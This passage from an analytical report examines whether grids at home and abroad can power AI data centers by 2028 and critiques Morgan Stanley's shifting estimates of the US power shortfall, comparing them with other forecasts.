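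Higher fuel costs affect other regions more. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) reports that disrupted gas markets have made electricity more expensive to generate in many countries. REGlobal's *Global mid year electricity update report* says major economies had so far adapted to the loss of liquefied natural gas shipped through the Strait of Hormuz. Saudi gas plants burn domestic gas, which does not pass through the strait.

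### Japan, South Korea, India and Malaysia

The IEA forecasts that Japan's data centers will add about 0.8 GW of average demand between 2025 and 2028. Japan can meet that by restarting nuclear reactors. Fourteen of its 33 operable reactors had restarted by early 2026, and three more, totaling 3.3 GW, were due to follow in 2026 and 2027 or soon after. Earlier restarts have been delayed, but one or two of these three would be enough. Chen and colleagues also rate Japan as able to absorb new data centers, with demand below a tenth of generating capacity.

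South Korea has less spare generating capacity. Its demand reached a record 104 GW in August 2025, when the reserve margin was 9.4%. Owners expect to close 7.5 GW of coal plants by 2030, and the first national battery auction awarded only 565 MW.

Data centers in India will compete for power with growing demand from other users. Peak demand was 250 GW in 2024. If it grows 6.4% a year, the rate the IEA expects for total demand, India will need about 16 GW more each year, and a 1 GW campus would add the equivalent of about three weeks of that growth. pv magazine USA reports that India added 48.3 GW of solar in 2025, which helps during the day but not in the evening. More than 120 GW of transmission capacity links India's five regional grids, so a campus in one region can draw on plants in another when the lines have room.

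Malaysia has taken on data centers that might otherwise have gone to Singapore, which has little land and imports most of its fuel. Malaysia's state utility plans to spend $10 billion on grid upgrades to support data centers. The IEA expects Malaysian electricity demand to grow by 3.2% a year through 2030, barely above the 3% rate of 2018–2025. That forecast looks low if the utility's plans go ahead. Gas plants are likely to supply most of the growth, and the IEA expects their share of generation to rise from 33% to 41%. Water could also be a constraint. Residents of Johor, the state next to Singapore, protested in February over how much data centers use, according to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*.

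### The grids compared

The growth figures below are averages over the year, calculated from the IEA's 2025 forecast. The vendors' plans imply larger increases outside the United States and China.

| Grid | Size | Data center demand | New supply | Main limit by 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1,508 GW peak | +9 GW, 2025–2028 | 105 GW a year besides wind and solar | Chips |
| European Union | 300 GW average | +2.5 GW, 2025–2028 (all Europe) | Over 400 GW of renewables, 2026–2030 | Connections in the main hubs |
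| Ireland | – | 22% of electricity in 2024 | New data centers must bring their own | Dublin's grid, turbines |
| Britain | 45 GW peak | 50 GW proposed | 283 GW in the reformed queue | Connections |
| Saudi Arabia | 31% of Middle East demand | 1.9 GW planned by 2030 | 3.6 GW of gas, 15 GW of solar and wind | Chip licenses, security |
| Japan | – | +0.8 GW, 2025–2028 | 3.3 GW of reactors | Restart delays |
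| South Korea | 104 GW peak | – | 7.5 GW of coal closing by 2030 | Thin summer margin |
| India | 250 GW peak | – | 48 GW of solar in 2025 | Growth in other demand |
| Malaysia | – | More than doubling across Southeast Asia by 2030 | $10 billion of grid upgrades | Grid, gas and water |

China has by far the most room, and it is the country to which American companies can't send their chips.

### How far chips can move to the power

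An American company that can't get power at home could install its chips in another country. Moving the chips is the easy part, since a cargo plane can carry several Vera Rubin racks, each of which uses 227 kW. To use 5 GW of site power, a company would need to ship about 1.2 million Vera Rubin GPUs, or roughly 16,000 racks.

Export controls rule out China, slow data center projects in the Gulf, and matter less for Europe, Japan and Canada. The US government also worries that chips sold to Southeast Asia end up in China, and in July 2025 Malaysia began requiring permits to re-export American AI chips. Canada is legally the simplest choice and shares a border with the United States, but four reactors at Ontario's Pickering nuclear plant, with 2.2 GW in total, were due to shut for refurbishment at the end of 2026.

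European law restricts sending personal data to countries with weaker protection, and governments, banks and hospitals often require their data to stay in their own country. These rules favor building data centers in Europe for European customers. They also mean that an American hospital's records or defense contract data may have to stay on American servers. Training on public text has few such restrictions.

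Distance is a smaller obstacle than it may seem. Light in a fiber-optic cable covers 10,000 km in about 50 milliseconds, so a question sent from Virginia to the Gulf and back takes a little over a tenth of a second longer. A chatbot user waiting several seconds for an answer would hardly notice. An AI agent that sends 100 requests in a row to software in Virginia would lose more than ten seconds, so it would do better to run near that software. During training, GPUs exchange data constantly, so they need to be on one campus or on closely linked ones, but those can be anywhere with good fiber connections.

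Even so, data centers still cluster around cities and fiber networks, according to both *The IEA Weighs in*, from the newsletter currentclimatedp, and Singh (2026), *The Energy and AI Nexus*, a presentation for the IEA. They do so partly because cloud customers already keep their data and software there. Singh warns that this clustering strains local grids. The newsletter suggests that the shift from training to inference may favor modest sites near users over remote gigawatt campuses. If inference stays near cities, moving abroad would mean joining the grid connection queues in London, Frankfurt and Dublin.

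Time is the main limit on what foreign grids can supply by 2028. The IEA says a data center can be running in two to three years, so one started this month would open between December 2028 and December 2029. Only foreign projects that already have a site and a grid connection can use chips meant for stalled American projects. Foreign buyers wait in the same queue for gas turbines as American ones.

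Each percentage point of the world's AI capacity that moves out of the United States lowers American demand at the end of 2028 by 0.8–1.3 GW. Morgan Stanley recently cut its estimate of the US share from 60% to 55%, which lowers American demand by 4–6.5 GW. A second shift of that size would raise the demand other countries have to supply from 24–36 GW to about 28–43 GW, far more than most of their energy planners expect. A further shift of one or two points, or 1–3 GW, seems more likely by 2028, mainly to France, the Gulf and Malaysia.

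## Estimates of the 2028 shortfall and the case against them

The most widely quoted estimate of the power shortfall for American data centers comes from the investment bank Morgan Stanley. In October it put the gap at 32 GW by 2028, about 34% of what developers will need, according to EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Projects 32-Gigawatt U.S. Data Center Power Gap by 2028*. Since the end of 2024 the same research team, led by Stephen Byrd, has given figures for 2028 from 1 GW to 70 GW. Part of that spread comes from rising chip forecasts, and the rest from which years the team counted and whether it had already subtracted the power developers can get without an ordinary new grid connection.

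### How the bank calculates the gap

Byrd's team starts from chip shipments instead of data center announcements. *Can the grid deliver the watts the chips have already ordered?* (Waggs, 2026), a pseudonymous newsletter, describes the steps, based on a workbook the bank sent to clients in June. The team divides the number of chips by eight to get the number of servers, multiplies by the power of a matching Dell server, adds 10% for storage and then adds cooling. This gives about 109 GW for the world's AI data centers by 2028, and the team assigns roughly 60% of that to the United States.

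| Step in the June calculation | 2026–28 |
|---|---|
| Power that new US data centers need | 67.6 GW |
| Sites under construction (19.8 GW, of which 75% finish) | −14.9 GW |
| Spare or contracted grid capacity | −15.0 GW |
| Gross shortfall | 37.7 GW |
| Gas turbines, fuel cells, nuclear sites and converted bitcoin mines | −27 to −46 GW |
| Net shortfall | 11 GW, down to a surplus of 8 GW |

The bank calls the sources in the fifth row "time-to-power" solutions. The team gave each one a range and a probability, 75% for data centers at nuclear plants and 90% for the others. The midpoint of the supply range leaves a gap of about 1 GW, but the team expected supply to be nearer the low end, which leaves a gap of 11 GW.

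The larger October estimate is a shortfall of 32 GW, or 34% of the need, which implies a need of about 94 GW and a supply of about 62 GW. 李 reports that the bank expects about 19 GW of that supply from gas turbines and engines at data centers and about 6 GW from Bloom Energy's fuel cells. Grid capacity, sites under construction, nuclear sites and former bitcoin mines would have to supply the other 37 GW.

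The server figures in the June workbook look too low for the newest chips. Its 8.4 kW for a server with eight H100s almost exactly matches what Latif and colleagues measured in their stress test. But its 14.7 kW for a server with eight Rubin GPUs works out to 1.84 kW per GPU, and a Rubin GPU alone is rated at 2.3 kW. If Nvidia's customers run Rubin anywhere near that rating, the June estimate of demand was too low.

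### Two years of revisions

| Published | Years covered | Need | Gross shortfall | Net shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2025–28 | 57 GW | 36 GW | – |
| November 2025 | 2025–28 | 69 GW | 44 GW | 13 GW |
| December 2025 | 2025–28 | – | 47 GW | – |
| February 2026 | Through 2028 | 74 GW | 49 GW | – |
| March 2026 | Through 2028 | – | – | 9–18 GW |
| June 2026, workbook | 2026–28 | 68 GW | 38 GW | 1–11 GW |
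| June 2026, Byrd on a panel | Through 2028 | 80 GW | 55 GW | – |
| August 2026 | 2026–28 | 68 GW | 38 GW | – |
| September 2026 | Through 2028 | – | – | 33 GW |
| October 2026 | 2026–28 | 94 GW (implied) | – | 32 GW |
| End of October 2026 | Through 2028 | – | 70 GW | 43 GW |

Langer (2025), in *Finanshus*, quotes the original estimate, which subtracted 6 GW of sites under construction and 12–15 GW of grid access from the power needed. The published shortfall of 36 GW uses the top of the grid range, and the bottom would have given 39 GW. By November 2025 the need had risen by 12 GW and the supply by about 4 GW, so the shortfall had grown to 44 GW.

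The net shortfall in that note was about 13 GW, or up to 20% of the need, according to *Morgan Stanley sees up to 20% shortage of US power* (2025). This was probably the pessimistic end of the bank's range. Its low estimates for the four kinds of solution, weighted by the June probabilities, add up to 31 GW and leave exactly that gap. The middle estimates would have left less than 4 GW.

Three weeks later the team raised its estimate of the gross gap to 47 GW because it expected Nvidia to sell more chips, according to *Morgan Stanley names key winners amid growing AI power gap* (2025). The next increase, in Morgan Stanley's *Energy Markets Race to Solve the AI Power Bottleneck* (2026), also came from demand. The difference between need and gap was 25 GW, as in November. In March the bank estimated a net shortfall of 12–25% of the need, according to Lichtenberg's *Morgan Stanley warns an AI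 breakthrough Is coming in 2026* (2026).

The fall to 38 GW in June was mostly due to a change of dates. The workbook starts in 2026, so it excludes the chips and power added in 2025 from both need and supply. Two weeks later, in Morgan Stanley's *Roundtable* (2026), Byrd still spoke of 80 GW of need, 25 GW of grid access and a 55 GW gap, probably still counting from 2025. The 38 GW figure appeared again in August, in Lichtenberg's *‘Capital alone no longer clears a site’* (2026) and The Motley Fool (2026).

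Morgan Stanley's estimate of the net shortfall rose sharply, from 1–11 GW in the June workbook to September's 33 GW in Insider Monkey's *Morgan Stanley Sees a 33-GW AI Power Shortfall*. August's 38 GW is a gross figure, so it isn't comparable. Between June and October the need rose by about 26 GW, while the supply the bank counts rose by only about 5 GW from its low case. Nvidia gave its first guidance for fiscal 2028 in that period, which probably explains much of the increase in need. It would have risen even more if the bank hadn't also cut its estimate of the US share of world computing.

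Morgan Stanley reportedly raised its estimate again at the end of October, to 70 GW gross and 43 GW net. The 27 GW difference roughly equals the turbines, engines and fuel cells in the earlier October estimate plus a little nuclear power. Byrd's team may have stopped counting bitcoin mines as a separate source, but this is a guess. EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Sees Five Gigawatts of U.S. Data Center Capacity Moving*, from November 11, still gives the lower figure of 32 GW for the gap.

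That article also reports the bank's latest change, which is that about 5 GW of US data center capacity planned for 2028 may open in 2029 instead. If the power estimate includes those buildings and they have no supply yet, the delay moves up to 5 GW of the gap from 2028 to 2029.

Estimates that run to 2029 are much higher. The Chinese financial news service Cailian Press gives the fullest version, in which 160 GW of new demand from 2026 to 2029 meets these supplies:

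- 36.2 GW of extra capacity on the existing grid
- 22.8 GW of on-site equipment that developers have already bought
- 21.8 GW of sites under construction that have a grid connection
- 2.8 GW of nuclear power, weighted by probability

The gap is 76.5 GW, though EconoTimes gives about 72 GW for the same year. The bank therefore expects 2029 alone to add about 66 GW of need, compared with 94 GW over the previous three years. The same analysts can produce headlines of "77 GW" and "32 GW" in the same month, and if chip deliveries slipped by a few months, many gigawatts would move from one figure to the other.

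### Maximum output, firm output and average use

The on-site plants in the tally may not reliably supply their full rated output. In its world forecast for turbines, engines and fuel cells, Morgan Stanley assumes that data centers need 20% spare capacity, so 149 GW of equipment in 2030 can reliably supply only about 120 GW. It is unclear from reports on the US tally whether the bank made the same deduction there. If the tally's 25 GW of turbines, engines and fuel cells is rated output, a 20% reserve would reduce it to about 21 GW, and the 35–45% reserve that an isolated site needs would reduce it to 17–19 GW. Depending on the reserve, the gap would be 4–8 GW larger.

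Adjusting demand works in the other direction, because Morgan Stanley's 94 GW is the power required to run the new equipment at close to full load, and actual use will be lower. Goldman Sachs expects actual use to rise from about 31 GW in 2025 to 66 GW in 2027 and 108 GW in 2030, according to 金融界's *GPU在进场，电还没来* (2026). Steady growth between the last two figures gives 78 GW in 2028, an increase of 47 GW over 2025. That is half of Morgan Stanley's figure, so the two banks agree if new data centers use about half of their maximum, as Berkeley Lab assumes for grid connections. Subtracting grid capacity from Goldman's figure would remove most of the gap, but only because Goldman's figure is average use and the grid has to meet the peak.

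The bank is not always careful with units on its public pages. In its February article, it forecasts that data center consumption will rise by "nearly 126 GW annually through 2028". A constant load of 126 GW uses about 1,100 TWh a year. In the same article, the bank expects the world's total electricity use to grow by a little over 1,000 TWh a year, with data centers accounting for less than a fifth of that growth, so the 126 GW is probably a total for several years.

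### Who gains from a large gap

Morgan Stanley has a commercial interest in the subject. In June, Byrd shared a panel with a senior banker to power companies and the head of the bank's infrastructure investing in the Americas, who described developing power assets as "a big focus for us". Byrd says he studies bottlenecks because that is usually where "clients make the most money". The December 2025 note named the companies best placed to profit, including the bitcoin miner IREN and Bloom Energy. In October the team used the 2029 gap, plus about 40 GW of demand from other businesses, to estimate a $240 billion market for on-site power equipment.

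This interest doesn't make the estimate wrong, and the bank did cut its US share even though that lowered the gap. But sources that don't sell power stocks give the estimate weaker support. The chip makers' guidance implies that US data centers will need another 23–73 GW between the end of 2025 and the end of 2028, and the bank's 94 GW is well above that range. If the need were 73 GW and the bank's supply figures were right, the net gap would be 11 GW.

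### Musk's 15 GW and TrendForce's 170 GW

Elon Musk told the G20 on September 1 that AI faces a power shortfall of at least 15 GW in 2027. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Musk warns G20 of a 15 gigawatt AI power shortfall by 2027* (2026) reproduces the post behind the headlines. In it, Musk shared a summary of the speech that his own chatbot, Grok, had written for another user, and called it a "Summary of my G20 address". The summary has Musk attributing the number to a "consensus" without naming anyone. The figure could be a rounded analyst's estimate, but Morgan Stanley's published figures run to 2028 or 2029, and none is 15 GW for 2027.

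A 15 GW shortfall is also hard to reconcile with chip sales. Nvidia and Broadcom may ship 27–32 GW of equipment worldwide in 2027, with 15–18 GW going to the United States. The shortfall would leave about half of the world's new equipment without power, or nearly all of the American share. The claim makes more sense if it includes chips left over from earlier years, though Musk's summary doesn't mention them.

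TrendForce, a market research firm, estimates a gap of more than 170 GW in 2030, according to 金融界. The estimate compares the demand implied by server shipments with the capacity the grid can deliver. It leaves out on-site plants, so it is closer to Morgan Stanley's gross shortfall than to its net one, though it extends two years further. 金融界 warns against subtracting one firm's measure from another's, and describes the American problem as one of timing. In a survey by Bloom Energy, which sells fuel cells to customers who don't want to wait for the grid, utilities' delivery dates were on average 1.5 to 2 years later than the big cloud companies wanted.

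### Whether chips or power run out first

If factories can't make the chips in the forecast, part of the power shortfall won't occur. Enverus treats AI growth as a manufacturing question and recommends that investors check five indicators every quarter, including orders for EUV machines and the use of packaging plants. Nvidia's chief financial officer expected in August that supply would limit sales through January 2028.

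But 李 reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Broadcom's Hock Tan have recently described power as harder to arrange than chips or memory. Morgan Stanley's analysts believe the two companies' guidance already allows for shortages of land, power and buildings, and they expect no material effect on the companies' 2027 results.

If that belief is correct, the bank's own tally counts the power limit twice, because it starts from guidance that already leaves out the chips nobody can plug in. The objection is strongest for 2027, which the guidance covers. It is weaker for 2028, because the analysts' forecasts for that year rest on much less information from the companies. Most of the growth in the gap comes late in the period.

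Chip supply and electricity can each be the limit in different places at the same time. A company with a finished building and a live substation is waiting for chips from Nvidia, while Amazon has GB300 racks in warehouses because some of its sites lack electricity. The record-high price of renting a GPU is consistent with either shortage, since it reflects the scarcity of chips that are already running. The number of uninstalled chips would be a better test. So far that number looks small, which suggests that chip supply was still the tighter limit for the industry as a whole in 2026.

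### Power as a cost

Epoch AI has argued that power adds to American AI companies' costs but is not a hard limit on them. In its view, a company willing to pay more than other buyers can always find another source, such as engines, fuel cells or solar panels with batteries, and electricity is a small part of what an AI data center costs.

Morgan Stanley's own figures support much of this. The bank estimates that grid power costs $89 per megawatt-hour and fuel cell power $131. The $42 difference is under 2% of the roughly $2,400 that a megawatt-hour earns at October's GPU rental prices. The bank also estimates that each year of waiting for power has an opportunity cost of about $4,500 per kilowatt in idle computing equipment, or $42 per megawatt-hour when spread over 15 years. Fuel cells therefore recover their extra cost if they bring a site online one year sooner. Grid connections take five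 to seven years, and adding the opportunity cost of that wait raises the cost of grid power to $323 per megawatt-hour, though no one actually pays that price.

Big technology companies are investing in energy developers. Alphabet bought Intersect for $4.75 billion, whose energy and data center projects should have 10.8 GW of power capacity in operation or development by 2028. OpenAI and SoftBank each put $500 million into SB Energy, which is building a 1.2 GW data center for OpenAI in Texas along with its power supply.

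However, money helps only if there is equipment to buy. On this point, Morgan Stanley's equipment forecast favors Epoch's side. The bank expects the world's makers of turbines, engines and fuel cells to have spare capacity in 2027 and 2028, followed by a shortage of about 15 GW in 2029 and about 29 GW in 2030. That is hard to reconcile with its estimate of a 32 GW net US gap in 2028. The world surplus may be smaller than the US gap, and two engine makers, INNIO and Caterpillar, have already sold the relevant capacity through 2028. The bank may also be underestimating how many more generators developers could still order next year.

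Money does less to secure local permission. In August the bank's analysts wrote that "capital alone no longer clears a site", and that opposition grows faster than a project's size. The bank cites outside estimates that developers canceled or delayed $156 billion of data center projects in 2025 and another $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Each sum represents about 2–3 GW if it includes the chips, at Huang's $60 billion per gigawatt, or 11–16 GW if it covers only the buildings, at $10–12 million per megawatt. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center project in the connection process. The bank expects the audit to disrupt schedules more than demand.

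Epoch's argument is strongest for the industry's total over several years and weakest for a particular campus in 2028, such as Oracle's in Wisconsin.

### New supply that the tally may miss

The bank's June estimate of 15 GW of spare grid capacity looks low beside the record 86 GW of plants that developers planned for 2026. That pace would add nearly 40 GW of firm capacity over three years, after allowing for delays, retirements and evening peaks. Other customers will take some of that 40 GW, and much of it is in the wrong place, so it is closer to the bank's 15 GW than it seems. The bank's October estimate of spare grid capacity, which runs to 2029, is 36 GW. Either the bank expects a lot of grid capacity to arrive in 2029 or it decided its earlier figure was too cautious.

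Waggs points out that the June list omits imports from Canada and demand response. Demand response could matter more, since a tenth of the 76 GW of theoretical headroom that Norris and colleagues found would close almost a quarter of the 32 GW gap. Canada can export less power while four reactors at Pickering are out of service.

### Weaker investment

A net shortfall is the difference between two larger numbers, so a modest change in demand can change it a lot. If US data centers needed 20% less than the 94 GW in the October estimate and supply stayed the same, the gap would fall from 32 GW to 13 GW. It would close if demand were about a third lower.

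AI shares dropped sharply this autumn, partly because investors thought the midterm elections would slow construction. Morgan Stanley considers the sell-off excessive and expects the big cloud companies to keep most of their spending plans. It recommends several of those companies' shares, but their plans are public. The AI labs that depend on Nvidia's investments and credit are a greater risk. But if Nvidia lost the quarter of its 2027 business that comes from them, the United States would need only about 2–3 GW less power for the chips sold that year. A slump would have to reach the cloud companies to close the power shortfall.

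### How a gap would appear

Nobody will be able to measure the forecast 32 GW shortfall directly, because customers can't use more grid power than the grid delivers. By the end of 2028, some of the forecast demand will have moved elsewhere, been delayed or disappeared, and the rest will match supply. An analyst whose forecast failed can therefore say that the shortage itself changed the outcome.

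The first sign of a shortfall would probably be chips sitting in storage, and changes to orders would follow. According to 李, Morgan Stanley expects customers that can't install their equipment to use up their stocks before ordering more, which would hurt suppliers of memory, optical parts, and analog and power-management chips most. Their customers often build up inventories, and these suppliers know less than Nvidia does about where their parts end up. Custom chips would be affected next, since the bank's analysts think they produce less computing per watt than Nvidia's GPUs. A company with a fixed power supply will install the most efficient chips it can get and postpone the rest.

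Part of the gap would raise prices for grid capacity, turbines and converted mines, and part would delay projects by a year or move them to another country. The 5 GW that the bank now expects in 2029 is an early example of such a delay, although the bank attributes it to construction. Chips that move abroad are easy to count twice, because the cut in the US share to 55% has probably already lowered the 94 GW figure.
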